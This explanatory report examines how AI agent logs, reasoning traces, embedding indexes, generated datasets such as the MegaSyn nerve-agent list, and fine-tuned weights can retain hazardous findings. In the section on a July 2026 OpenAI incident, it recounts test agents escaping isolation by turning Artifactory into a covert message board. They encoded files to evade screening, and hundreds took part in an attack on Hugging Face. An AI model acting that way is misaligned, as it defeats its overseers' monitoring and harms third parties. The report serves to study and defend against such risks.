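On 1 June, Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, published full circuits that needed about 1.5% more qubits than Google's secret ones and 6.5% to 10% fewer of the most resource-intensive operations. More than 100 people, working with AI agents, then competed in public to improve on such circuits. By 26 July, their best circuit had about half the score of Google's on a measure that multiplies the number of qubits by the number of resource-intensive operations, where lower is better. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026), in *ECDSA.Fail*,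 caution that the comparison is inexact because the two circuits do slightly different tasks.

Gidney, who designed the original improvement, did not expect the secret to last the year (*The French have the Quantum Circuits*, 2026). An earlier paper from the same group, on another subject, had already explained the key technique. Gidney adds that an announcement draws more people to a problem, and that knowing a solution exists can be enough to find it. This is close to what Bostrom calls an idea hazard. Gidney now favours open publication.

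The case is weak evidence about secrets in general, because the most important clue had already been published, but it shows the advantage of a ledger that omits the project's name. An entry marked "high severity" gives a rival almost nothing to search for, whereas Google's announcement identified the problem and gave a score to beat.

### Rebuilding a flaw from a rumour or a fix

With ordinary software, a much vaguer clue may be enough to find a flaw. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, shared a security fix for discussion in August 2026. About ten minutes later, his website began receiving probes for that kind of flaw. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes him as saying that his own AI agents could also find the flaw from a rough idea of what it was about. One Claude model refused the task, so he used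 DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose weights anyone can download.

This is one maintainer's experience, and the probes show that somebody was watching the project but don't establish that they had a working attack. Other evidence supports the same conclusion, though. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that small, cheap models recovered much of Anthropic's analysis of the best-known flaws it had found when given the relevant pieces of code. AISLE sells a competing system, and choosing the right piece of code is a large part of the work, but a rumour helps with that choice. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that downloadable models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability, down from six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

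A published fix is a much better clue because it shows which code changed. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's models recent security patches and asked for working attacks on the unpatched versions. Given 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview built eight attacks, the first in just under an hour. The fixes had been visible in Firefox's public code for a median of 19 days before users received them. Given 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is secret, it built eight attacks that each cost about $2,000 and gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

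In some ways, the tests are easier than real attacks. The Firefox attacks worked against a stand-alone version of the engine, not the whole browser, and a real attacker must also find targets and avoid detection. But in a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 such attacks took a month or more to appear. Even Microsoft's fairly quick automatic system takes about a week to get a patch to 90% of machines, and it forces a restart on day 11.

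Releasing a fix may also reveal the vulnerability, even if nobody writes a paper or an advisory about it, which complicates publication review. Withholding the fix would leave all users exposed, so the maintainer can only shorten the time between making the fix public and getting it onto users' machines.

### What a patch changes

Software flaws differ from dangerous molecules and pathogens because a patch can end most of the hazard. Once users have installed the patch, an old log describing the flaw is of little use to an attacker. Human biology cannot be patched, so a log describing a nerve poison stays dangerous for as long as the poison works. Whoever finds a software flaw can also report it to the maintainer, who can remove it, while a drug company that finds a poison by accident has no equivalent person to tell.

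Early reporting also helps because a flaw may not stay secret anyway. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before the company reported them. An attacker could also have found these flaws independently, even if the logs were secure.

Some systems get the patch very late or never. Medical devices, industrial controllers and cheap internet-connected gadgets may wait months for maintenance, and a log describing a flaw in one of them stays useful to an attacker until the flaw is fixed. Cryptographic weaknesses can be even harder to fix. Babbush and colleagues point to more than 1.7 million bitcoins in an old format that exposes them to a quantum attack. Owners who have lost their keys cannot move their coins to safety, and an upgrade for future transactions would not protect those coins.

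A log can also describe a mistake that many programs share. In such cases, Anthropic's policy is to notify all affected projects before publishing. If only one of them has installed a fix, the log can still help someone attack the rest. A team holding old logs therefore needs to know whether the other affected projects have also fixed the mistake before it relaxes its controls.

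## What agent logs and reasoning traces contain

When an agent finds a software flaw, its trajectory describes the flaw and also records where the agent looked first, which tools it used and why it gave up on other ideas. Someone who reads the whole trajectory may learn things that a bug report or paper would leave out.

### The parts of a trajectory

In the hypothetical search for a liver drug, the trajectory of the agent that first generated the poisonous compound might contain the following:

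| Part | In the liver-drug search | What a reader could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Instructions, the biological target and notes on earlier candidates | What the company is working on |
| Reasoning trace | The agent's guess at why the compound is so toxic | Which feature of the molecule matters |
| Tool call | The compound's structure, as input to a toxicity program | The exact structure and how to repeat the calculation |
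| Returned data | Scores for the compound and others like it | How dangerous each one may be |
| Failed attempts | Changes that did not make the compound safer | Which changes leave it poisonous |
| Notes to other agents | A warning to avoid this family of compounds | Where to look for more poisons |

The structure will probably appear several times in one file, because the agent sends it to a tool, gets it back with a score and then writes about it. Deleting only the agent's remarks removes the explanation but leaves the finding. Tool calls are also more exact than most papers because they include the program, the settings and the input, so a reader with the same software can rerun the calculation.

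### What failed attempts are worth

A drug-search log contains rejected poisons as well as attempts that fail for every purpose. Even the failed attempts can help a reader, who no longer has to try them.

Suppose there are *N* possible ways to do something, exactly one works, and nothing suggests which. Someone who tries them in random order needs (*N* + 1)/2 attempts on average. If a log rules out *k* of them, the average drops to

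$$\frac{N - k + 1}{2}$$

If only one of 20 possible methods works, finding it by trying them in random order takes 10.5 attempts on average. A log of 15 failed methods reduces the average to 3, and a log that includes the working method reduces it to 1. If each attempt takes a month in a laboratory, the first log saves an average of 7.5 months and the second saves 9.5. A log of all 19 failures saves as much time as the second, since only one method is left.

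Knowing what failed helps much less when the possibilities are nearly endless. Ruling out 100,000 molecules hardly narrows the search for a new one. A recorded failure can also mislead if the agent made a mistake and the method would have worked.

A small real example appears in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, describe a July 2026 incident at OpenAI. One agent passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. After reading that its predecessor had already inspected a piece of source code, the newer agent decided to skip that step. This is only one case, but it shows how a record of past work can help a reader with more resources continue where the first agent stopped.

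### What the answer leaves out

The developer or operator of a model may keep both its reasoning trace and its final answer. Three studies compared the two.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, gave harmful requests to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Another AI model, GPT-4o, judged the reasoning and the final answer separately. On most of the tests, it counted a text as safe if it contained nothing that would help with the request. These are the shares it judged safe:

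| Type of request | Number of requests | Final answers | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches of regulations or company policies | 5,694 | 51.6% | 48.5% |
| Help with cyberattacks | 377 | 7.4% | 4.8% |
| Misuse of a tool that runs code | 500 | 49.6% | 38.9% |
| Requests disguised to get past safeguards | 810 | 33.2% | 18.9% |

R1's reasoning was less safe than its final answers on every test, by 2.6 to 14.3 percentage points. A smaller version of R1 showed similar gaps. In the worst cases, the model worked through harmful techniques, noticed the problem and then refused to answer. A user who saw only the answer would think the model had revealed nothing harmful, but the log would contain the techniques.

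These figures are overall rates, so they don't show how many individual refusals followed harmful reasoning. In the cyberattack test, more than 90% of the final answers were already unsafe, so hiding the reasoning would have achieved little. R1 dates from early 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested models as personal assistants. They wrote 20 fictional user profiles with 26 facts each and combined them with eight situations, such as booking a restaurant table, to make 4,160 prompts. In each prompt, the model had to decide whether to share a particular fact. The researchers told it to use placeholders such as "<name>" in its reasoning instead of the real details.

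The models mostly did not follow this instruction. Across eight reasoning models, between 19% and 78% of traces contained private data, and at most about 5% contained a placeholder. Private data appeared in 49% of DeepSeek-R1's traces. When the researchers labelled 100 leaking traces by hand, about three-quarters of the labels were for restating a single fact. For example, a model that had to decide whether to reveal the user's age would begin by writing down the age.

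The reasoning also appeared in the answer in 5.6% of cases on average, and in 26.4% for the worst model. Having three of the models reason six times longer made their answers about 10 percentage points more private, but private data appeared about 12 points more often in their reasoning, and so can appear more often in logs that include it.

*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) measured how often protected information appeared in models' reasoning but not in their answers. Each model received three fictional personal records and a rule against giving a logged-in user anyone else's data. It then handled 630 requests, written in six languages and set in places such as a hospital portal and a tax office. Depending on the model, 3% to 49% of replies in which it finished reasoning exposed protected information only in the reasoning.

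Google's Gemma 4 31B had the lowest figure and Olmo 3.1 32B Think, an open American model, had the highest. Olmo's answers almost never contained protected data, so a test of its answers alone would have made it look very safe. A low figure is not always reassuring. The Swiss model Apertus 8B had a figure of 7%, mainly because 79% of its answers openly disclosed the data. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning did not significantly improve any of the models tested this way. When the user had asked only about the deadline for a form, one model copied other people's data into its reasoning in 32% of cases.

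### From private data to hazardous findings

Green and colleagues and Otroshi Shahreza studied personal data that they had put in the prompt. In a research run, the agent may generate a hazardous finding, or a tool may return it. Once the finding is in the model's context, though, a model that writes down someone's age while reasoning about whether to share it will probably also write down a molecule's structure while reasoning about what to do with it. An instruction to keep dangerous details out of the reasoning is therefore unlikely to be enough.

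The percentages from these two studies don't apply to research agents. The assistants tested were supposed to withhold a fact, whereas a research agent usually leaves something out of its report because it seems unimportant. The studies also don't show how often a research agent comes across something dangerous.

The R1 study measured harmful content, but only for requests that were harmful from the start. A search for a liver drug is legitimate, so the model may not refuse or be careful about what it writes. The R1 figures may be too low for hazardous findings that come up by accident, because no refusal would stop the agent from also including them in its notes and tool calls.

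### Copies outside the log

Logs are also copied into other systems. A project may keep them because the law requires it or because it wants to train models on them. Its other software may also make copies that nobody planned. A *cache* saves data so that a program can fetch it again quickly. Outside monitoring services may receive prompts and replies to track errors and costs. *Agent memory* is a set of notes that the software saves from one session and adds to the prompt of a later one.

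Otroshi Shahreza tested a simple form of this last kind of copy. He took conversations in which a model had refused a request but restated the protected record in its reasoning. He removed the original record, left the reasoning in place, and asked what the model had found. Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 conversations and Apertus 8B in 2 of 22, while the other models almost never did. Restricting the original data therefore doesn't fully protect it if the agent can still read its old reasoning.

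Copies of agents' records can also reach outside companies. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents put working files in public repositories on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. HiddenLayer, a security company, listed 544 objects in two of these repositories and retrieved 510 (*Dead Drops in Public*, 2026). They included the full session transcript, strategy notes, summary and error log of an earlier AI agent. As part of a routine safety check, Hugging Face had also sent the files to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, where paying researchers could still read them.

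### Rebuilding text from a search index

Another copy may exist in a form that doesn't look like text. To make a large archive searchable, a project often turns each passage into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages on similar subjects get similar lists. The process has three steps:

1. A program splits the logs into short passages and computes an embedding for each.
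2. It stores the embeddings in a *vector database*, often next to the original text.
3. When someone searches, it computes an embedding of the question and returns the passages whose embeddings are closest.

A common measure of closeness is the angle between the two lists. For embeddings **a** and **b**, it is

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{b}}{|\mathbf{a}|\,|\mathbf{b}|}$$

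The result is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

An attacker may be able to reconstruct a passage from its embedding, even though a person can't read the passage by looking at the numbers. Researchers call this *embedding inversion*. In 2020, Song and Raghunathan recovered 50% to 70% of the words in a sentence, according to *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026), which extends the attack to indexes of page images. In 2023, Morris and colleagues introduced vec2text, which trains a language model to reconstruct text from its embedding.

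In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) adapted vec2text to newer commercial systems and tested it on passages of 60 to 80 characters, with 800 in each of five categories. Against OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the attack reconstructed 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones exactly, ignoring capitalization and spacing. These rates are high enough to treat an embedding index as sensitive, but they may not apply to research logs, where passages are often much longer than the short sentences tested. An almost correct reconstruction of a molecular structure may also describe a different molecule.

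Attackers also need less preparation than before. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes Zero2Text, a 2026 method that needs no stolen examples of text paired with embeddings. A language model proposes sentences, and the attacker keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the stolen one. The attacker must still be able to send text to the embedding model that the project used, which is easy with a public commercial service but harder with a private model.

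Some defences are weak. One multiplies every embedding by a secret number *s*. But an attacker can divide the result by its own length, and for any positive *s* the secret number cancels out:

$$\frac{s\mathbf{a}}{|s\mathbf{a}|} = \frac{\mathbf{a}}{|\mathbf{a}|}$$

*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) concludes that this defence has no effect in practice. Adding random noise makes inversion harder, but enough noise also makes the search less accurate.

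Embedding inversion matters most when a project has deleted the text or restricted access to it but kept the index. If the database stores the passages next to their embeddings, a thief can read the passages directly.

### Seventy thousand messages

The July incident shows how large these records can become. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test whether its models could attack software with known flaws. It meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them began to communicate through Artifactory, a shared store of software packages. They left more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

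Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. They had about 1,300 trajectories, many of them several million tokens long. A token is a word or part of a word, and a person needs roughly 50 hours to read a million of them. The investigators relied on AI agents to search the records, which cost about $400,000 in computing credits. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only partly check.

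These AI analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered some of the agents in the incident. The investigators describe the analysts as often unreliable. The analysts tended to accept the point of view of the agent whose trajectory they were reading, and some of their errors went unnoticed for a while. But the investigators could not have covered so much material in six days without them.

According to Wijk and colleagues, the records also missed a small fraction of the agents' communication and activity. They estimate that they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. Some trajectories ended early, others had gaps where an agent's working environment had restarted, and some agents had exchanged files through other services.

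The investigators were trying to establish the whole sequence of events, but a thief would only need to find one valuable item in these records, which contained several. On 26 June, before the main incident, an agent in an earlier test found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. OpenAI reported it to JFrog, which makes the software, on 6 July. For the ten days in between, the agents' records described a working attack on a widely used product whose maker didn't know about the flaw.

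JFrog later credited OpenAI's models with finding nine previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and has patched them all, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI AI Model Used JFrog Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach*. JFrog (2026) puts the computing behind the whole chain of events at 3 million GPU hours, where one GPU hour is one AI chip running for an hour. Someone who stole the records could have learned of the flaws without doing any of that computing.

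### What automatic screening can catch

Since nobody can read this much text, a program has to do most of the searching for hazards in a project's logs. The simplest kind looks for known words, patterns or items on a list. It could flag the structures of known chemical weapons, or every molecule with a toxicity score above some limit. The second rule would catch the compound in the liver-drug example. Such rules take little compute and work well on plain text in a standard format. OpenAI used a simple text search to find 1,196 trajectories of agents that had used the message board.

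A new kind of poison won't be on any list, however, and an agent may discuss it without running a toxicity test. Finding such a discussion requires a program that can judge what a passage means. In *Safer Reasoning Traces*, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of detecting personal data in model output: fixed rules, a simple statistical classifier, a program that recognises names and similar items, and a language model acting as a judge. None was best for every model they tested. Hazards are probably harder to detect than personal data, because a card number has a recognisable form, while recognising a dangerous molecule or method may take an expert.

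Language models also seem to judge reasoning less consistently than answers. Otroshi Shahreza had two models check for leaks and compared their results with those of fixed rules. The models agreed with the rules on about 95% of answers but on only 74% and 85% of reasoning traces, partly because they counted some mentions that the rules deliberately ignored. The study also found that a filter for names and numbers would miss a one-word answer such as "yes" that confirms someone's diagnosis. A research log has the same problem if an agent asks a tool whether a compound is more toxic than a known poison and the tool returns only "true".

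False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose an archive has 100,000 entries, of which ten are hazardous, and a program flags 95% of the hazardous entries and 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag nine or ten real hazards and about 1,000 harmless entries, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. An expert who spends a minute on each flagged entry could still check them all in about 17 hours, far less time than reading the whole archive would take. These rates are invented, and a program that looks for unfamiliar hazards may do much worse.

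Screening also fails when the program cannot read the text. On OpenAI's message board, agents split 5,855 files into more than a million encoded fragments, about 180 per file. A program that checked one entry at a time would have found only meaningless letters. Wijk and colleagues decoded 4,489 of the files but ran or inspected far fewer. Many of the files that HiddenLayer recovered were encrypted, and the company could not read them. No program can screen activity that was never logged.

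The screening program can copy a finding into its own output. Ahrend and colleagues noticed that their language-model judge tended to write long replies, which risked leaking more data, so they limited it to a short fixed format. A hazard screener needs a similar limit. It could report the suspicious entry's number and a general category, without quoting the entry or explaining why it is dangerous.

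Someone must then understand what the alert means. On 27 June, the day after the agent found the flaw in Artifactory, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network activity. Staff traced it to the ExploitGym test and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. The run continued until the software failed under the load a week later.

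## Datasets that a research system generates

An agent's logs are long and disorderly, but the datasets it generates are usually tables with one result and its score in each row. The best-known dangerous dataset predates today's research agents. In 2021, a small American drug company preparing for a conference used its own software to generate 40,000 molecules that might be as deadly as a nerve agent.

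### The MegaSyn experiment

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company of just over a dozen people, looks for drugs against rare and infectious diseases. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited it to speak about how someone could misuse drug-discovery AI. Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, had never thought about the question, and they decided to try misusing their own program, MegaSyn.

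MegaSyn uses a generative model to propose new molecules and other models to score them. Predicted toxicity normally lowers a molecule's score, which steers the search towards safer drugs. Ekins and Urbina made toxicity raise the score instead, and looked for molecules similar to the nerve agent VX. In under six hours, the program produced 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the pair needed only a little programming, open-source data and a 2015 Mac.

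The list included VX and many other known chemical weapons, although the training data contained none of them. It also included many new molecules that the scoring models rated as more toxic than VX.

The team did not make any of the molecules, measure their toxicity or use software to check whether anyone could make them. Ekins and Urbina were uneasy enough that they decided not to narrow down the list, even on a computer. Urbina told The Verge in March 2022 that some of the predictions were bound to be false positives. The known weapons on the list suggest that the search had reached a dangerous area, but they don't show how many of the other molecules would be toxic, and testing the whole list at one molecule a day would take almost 110 years.

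Urbina, Ekins and two colleagues described the experiment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022. They withheld details of the method from readers but made them available to the journal's reviewers. Publication review worked as intended, since readers got a warning without full instructions. But the list already existed before the conference talk, and the review had no effect on it.

The team wrote that they could easily erase the molecules but "cannot delete the knowledge of how to recreate them". They did not say that they had erased the molecules. Neither Urbina's interview with The Verge nor WRAL TechWire's later profile of Ekins mentions what happened to the file or who had copies. WRAL TechWire reports that the company did no further testing and that Ekins later met with the White House science office, the CIA, and the Defense and State departments.

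### Doubts about the list

Most critics doubted that the molecules would be much use, though they did not dispute that the experiment was easy. In *A different shade of grey*, a reply published that April, von Csefalvay (2022) argues that a weapon must be not only toxic but also stable enough to use and possible to produce in quantity. He adds that existing nerve agents are already lethal enough for any attacker, and that the antidotes to them should also work against new agents of the same type.

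In *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (2022), Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues at Spiez Laboratory cite a published reply by Blum, "No chemical killer AI (yet)", for the view that making a traditional chemical weapon by a known method is easier than working out how to make a new one. They still call the experiment in the MegaSyn paper, which one of them co-wrote, a wake-up call.

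The toxicity scores are also uncertain. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Chemistry* (Saeed, Hotchkiss and colleagues, 2023) reports a talk by MIT researcher Connor Coley at a workshop held by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Coley considered the concern obvious but said that people should not overblow it, and that users should always ask which molecules a model's predictions are reliable for. This is a problem for MegaSyn because, in the team's own comparison, the generated molecules were quite unlike those used to build its toxicity model, and predictions are usually least reliable for such molecules.

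Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly failed to turn theory into practice, and that new regulation could be premature. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought generating candidates so quickly could still speed up weapons development. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, thought the team was right to stop once it had demonstrated the threat.

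*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of drug-design methods, separates two claims that the debate tended to mix. The experiment showed how easily someone can redirect a drug-design model, but not that the molecules it produced are toxic. The critics mostly question the second claim. If they are right, the file of 40,000 molecules is less dangerous than its size suggests, and much of the hazard is in the method, which can be described in one sentence.

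### Cheap lists and costly measurements

A dataset is *regenerable* if someone can easily make it again, or make another just as useful, from a short recipe. The MegaSyn list is an example. Urbina told The Verge that a person who could code and knew some machine learning could probably build something similar in a weekend, using free software and public data. Erasing every copy would therefore probably delay such a person by only about a weekend.

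Other datasets contain measurements that took months of laboratory work or a large budget. If the owner deletes every copy, anyone who wants the results has to repeat the experiments.

Suppose it costs *R* to make a dataset again and *A* to obtain an existing copy. A person who obtains the copy saves

$$R - A$$

and deleting every copy takes this saving away. If a generated list costs $1,000 to remake and $500 to steal, deletion costs the would-be thief only $500. If a table contains measurements of 5,000 compounds at $200 each, it costs $1 million to remake, and deletion costs the same thief $999,500. These prices are invented, but the real gap could easily be as large.

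*R* also depends on who is trying. Urbina thought that someone who knew no chemistry would probably generate molecules of little use, so a finished list is worth more to that person than to an expert. Campbell, Herington and White (2026), in *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, warn that a state may be able to rebuild a whole dataset. Von Csefalvay thinks a state could run some simple biochemical tests for cents per compound. Even at a dollar each, the 5,000 measurements would cost $5,000. Long animal studies would still be far more expensive, so the cost of laboratory data depends on the kind of test.

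Measurements can also become easier to replace over time. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, published in June 2026, describes biological models that increasingly predict which hosts a virus can infect, something that used to require experiments on animals. A table that only a well-equipped laboratory could produce today may be reproducible without one in a few years.

Some datasets are easy for their owner to remake but hard for anyone else. If the company searching for a liver drug scores its molecules with a model trained on its own unpublished measurements, it can rebuild its candidate table in an afternoon, but an outsider without access to the model or the measurements can't.

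| Dataset | What someone needs to remake it | What deleting every copy achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules generated with public data and free software | Some skill and a few hours of computing | Little |
| Molecules scored with a private model | The model, or the measurements behind it | Something, if both are secure |
| Laboratory measurements | The same experiments again | Much, unless the tests are cheap |

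A project that deletes a list that can be regenerated should also check its logs, because the tool calls recorded there may be all someone needs to produce the list again.

Setting policy is difficult because owners have the least reason to delete the data whose deletion would help most. A company that can remake a list overnight loses almost nothing by erasing it, and may as well do so, if only to keep it from an unskilled thief. But the company will not want to erase measurements that cost a million dollars. Other researchers may also need these measurements. Campbell and colleagues describe a shortage of data as a major obstacle in scientific machine learning, and chemists use toxicity data to avoid harming patients. Restricting access to such data is often more realistic than deleting them.

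### When harmless entries add up

A dataset can be dangerous even if no single entry is. This *hazard by compilation* arises when someone collects harmless entries in one place, ranks them, or adds a label that shows which ones matter.

For example, suppose a company has a list of 10,000 molecules, of which 1% are extremely toxic and 5% are easy to make, and that the two properties are unrelated. The number with both is

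$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.05 = 5$$

A person who has only the list must consider 10,000 molecules. A column of toxicity scores reduces this to 100, and a column for ease of production reduces it to five. Joining the columns makes the search 2,000 times shorter, even though it reveals nothing new about any molecule.

Research agents routinely compile data like this, as in the database that Müller and colleagues built. Sorting the table is enough to produce a ranked list of poisons, even if no one decided to create one. A reviewer who checks the rows one at a time could still approve every row.

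Campbell and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing the most dangerous rows makes a dataset safer to share. They trained models on data without the highest values, for instance the top 10%, and concluded that omission doesn't stop a model from extrapolating from the remaining rows to the missing ones. MegaSyn also produced nerve agents that were not in its training data. In an earlier version of the same work, Campbell, Herington and White (2023) were more optimistic, because they found that omission often made the predictions unreliable enough to reduce the risk.

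Their alternative is to keep the sensitive rows but replace each molecule with a similar one, so that a model learns the wrong associations for the most dangerous part of the data. They tried this on simulated data and on measurements of how readily molecules dissolve in a fatty liquid compared with water. The replacements made predictions worse in the sensitive range, but they did not test the method on toxicity. A drug company using such a model would get poorer warnings about the most toxic molecules, which it most needs to avoid.

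Removing the column of structures from a table may not hide all of them. Campbell and colleagues point to earlier research in which a molecule's mass was sometimes enough to work out its structure.

### From records to training data

Research teams can also train new models on the records of old agents, as the developers of Athanor suggested. A typical process would be:

1. Collect the trajectories of finished runs.
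2. Keep those that ended well, for example because the result passed a test.
3. Remove duplicates, damaged files and anything that a safety filter flags.
4. Split each trajectory into examples that show the model the record so far and the step that came next.
5. Fine-tune a model on these examples.

The second step selects for success rather than safety. In the liver-drug search, the agent generated the poisonous compound, recognised it as toxic and moved on to a better candidate, as its developers wanted. Its trajectory would therefore look like a good example for training a new model, even though it includes the poisonous compound.

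The third step has to catch every mention of the compound. Suppose it appears five times in each of the four agents' trajectories, and a filter catches each mention with a probability of 95%. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one mention gets through is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

On average, one of the twenty mentions gets past the filter. In practice, the filter's mistakes probably aren't independent. The same molecule can be written as several different lines of text, and a filter that doesn't recognise one of these forms will miss that form every time. Converting all structures to a standard form before filtering would help, though not with a passage that describes a molecule in words.

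Generated tables can enter training more directly, as in the earlier example, where the team exported its candidate table and fine-tuned a model on it. Regardless of how much a model retains of a structure it has seen once or twice, a developer who trains on old records makes new copies of them, often for a different team with different access rules.

### Traits that pass through filtered data

Experiments on *subliminal learning* suggest that a filter can remove every visible sign of something and still let part of it through. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the design and repeat it:

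1. Researchers tell one model, the *teacher*, that it loves a certain animal, such as cats. They then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. The researchers fine-tune a second model, the *student*, on the remaining numbers. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

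The student sometimes names the teacher's animal much more often than before, though the teacher's data contained only numbers. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when the teacher wrote computer code or reasoning traces, which are closer to what a research agent produces. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), which studies how traits pass through successive generations of models, reports that the filter in Cloud and colleagues' number experiments removed 23% to 38% of the data, yet the trait survived.

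Later work found that the effect is easily lost. Nief and colleagues trained students on 10,000 lists of numbers and asked each student 50 questions, 100 times each. In one experiment with Qwen, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. The model was tested with the same *system prompt* as in training, meaning the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. Without a system prompt, the share was only 12.9%.

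The method of fine-tuning mattered as well. Most of these experiments use *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If *W*₀ is a table of original weights, the new table is, apart from a scaling factor,

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where *B* and *A* are two much smaller tables. Their shared dimension, the *rank*, limits how complex the change can be. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks, which differed from animal to animal, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They conclude that it is a fragile by-product of LoRA. This may not explain every case. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning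 service works.

The teacher and the student also normally start from the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) uses this design and attributes the effect to the student learning a *steering vector*, a direction in the model's internal calculations that pushes its answers a certain way. Research systems often meet this same-model condition because they repeatedly fine-tune descendants of one original model.

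A trait can also pass through scores. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model scored a student model's answers, and the student learned from the scores. The experiments covered 48 combinations of student, trait, type of data and way of giving the judge its preference. The judge's trait passed to the student in some combinations but not reliably in others, and the researchers detected no transfer when they built the judge on a different model from the student. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) compared 30 traits and found that the strength of the effect varied greatly among them.

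The responsible examples are difficult to remove because they look like all the others. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) concludes that developers can't reliably find and delete them using *data attribution*, which estimates which training examples caused a model's behaviour.

These experiments all show the transfer of traits, such as a fondness for wolves, and not of specific findings, such as a molecule's structure or the location of a software flaw, which involve much more detail. At lower ranks, Nief and colleagues could reproduce most of the effect with a single direction of change in the weights. One direction may be enough to make a model mention wolves more often, but it seems poorly suited to encoding the exact arrangement of dozens of atoms.

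If a developer removes every mention of the poisonous compound from the training data, there is little reason to expect the new model to learn its structure through subliminal learning. A capable drug-design model might still generate the compound on its own, as MegaSyn did with VX.

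## What trained weights retain, and whether it can be removed

Nobody can search a checkpoint for a molecule's structure the way they can search a log or a table. If the company in the liver-drug example fine-tunes a model on its candidate table, the new model may reproduce the poisonous compound, propose others like it, or do neither. Somebody has to prompt or retrain the model to find out, and the company has to change or discard the weights to remove the compound.

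### How fine-tuning changes the weights

A language model predicts the next token from the text so far. Fine-tuning repeats four steps over many examples:

1. A program shows the model the beginning of an example, such as the first few characters of a molecule's structure.
2. The model gives a probability to every possible next token.
3. The program calculates the *loss*, a number that is large if the model gave the correct token a low probability.
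4. It changes each weight slightly, in whichever direction lowers the loss.

If θ stands for all the weights and *x* is an example made up of several tokens, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

and each step replaces θ with

$$\theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

The gradient ∇*L* shows how the loss changes with each weight, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

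Each training step changes a huge number of weights by tiny amounts, and the next example changes many of the same weights again. What the model learned about the compound therefore has no separate location in the file that someone could find and erase.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that models repeat more of their training text when they are larger, when the text appears more often in the data and when the user supplies more of it as a prompt. In the liver-drug example, the compound has one row in the candidate table but about twenty mentions in the agents' trajectories, so a model trained on the trajectories is more likely to remember it than one trained on the table.

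### Memory and skill

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation from extraction, which people often confuse. A model has *memorised* a piece of training data if its weights hold that data in some form. *Extraction* means that the model reproduces the data in its output. Extraction requires memorisation, but a model may have memorised text that nobody manages to extract.

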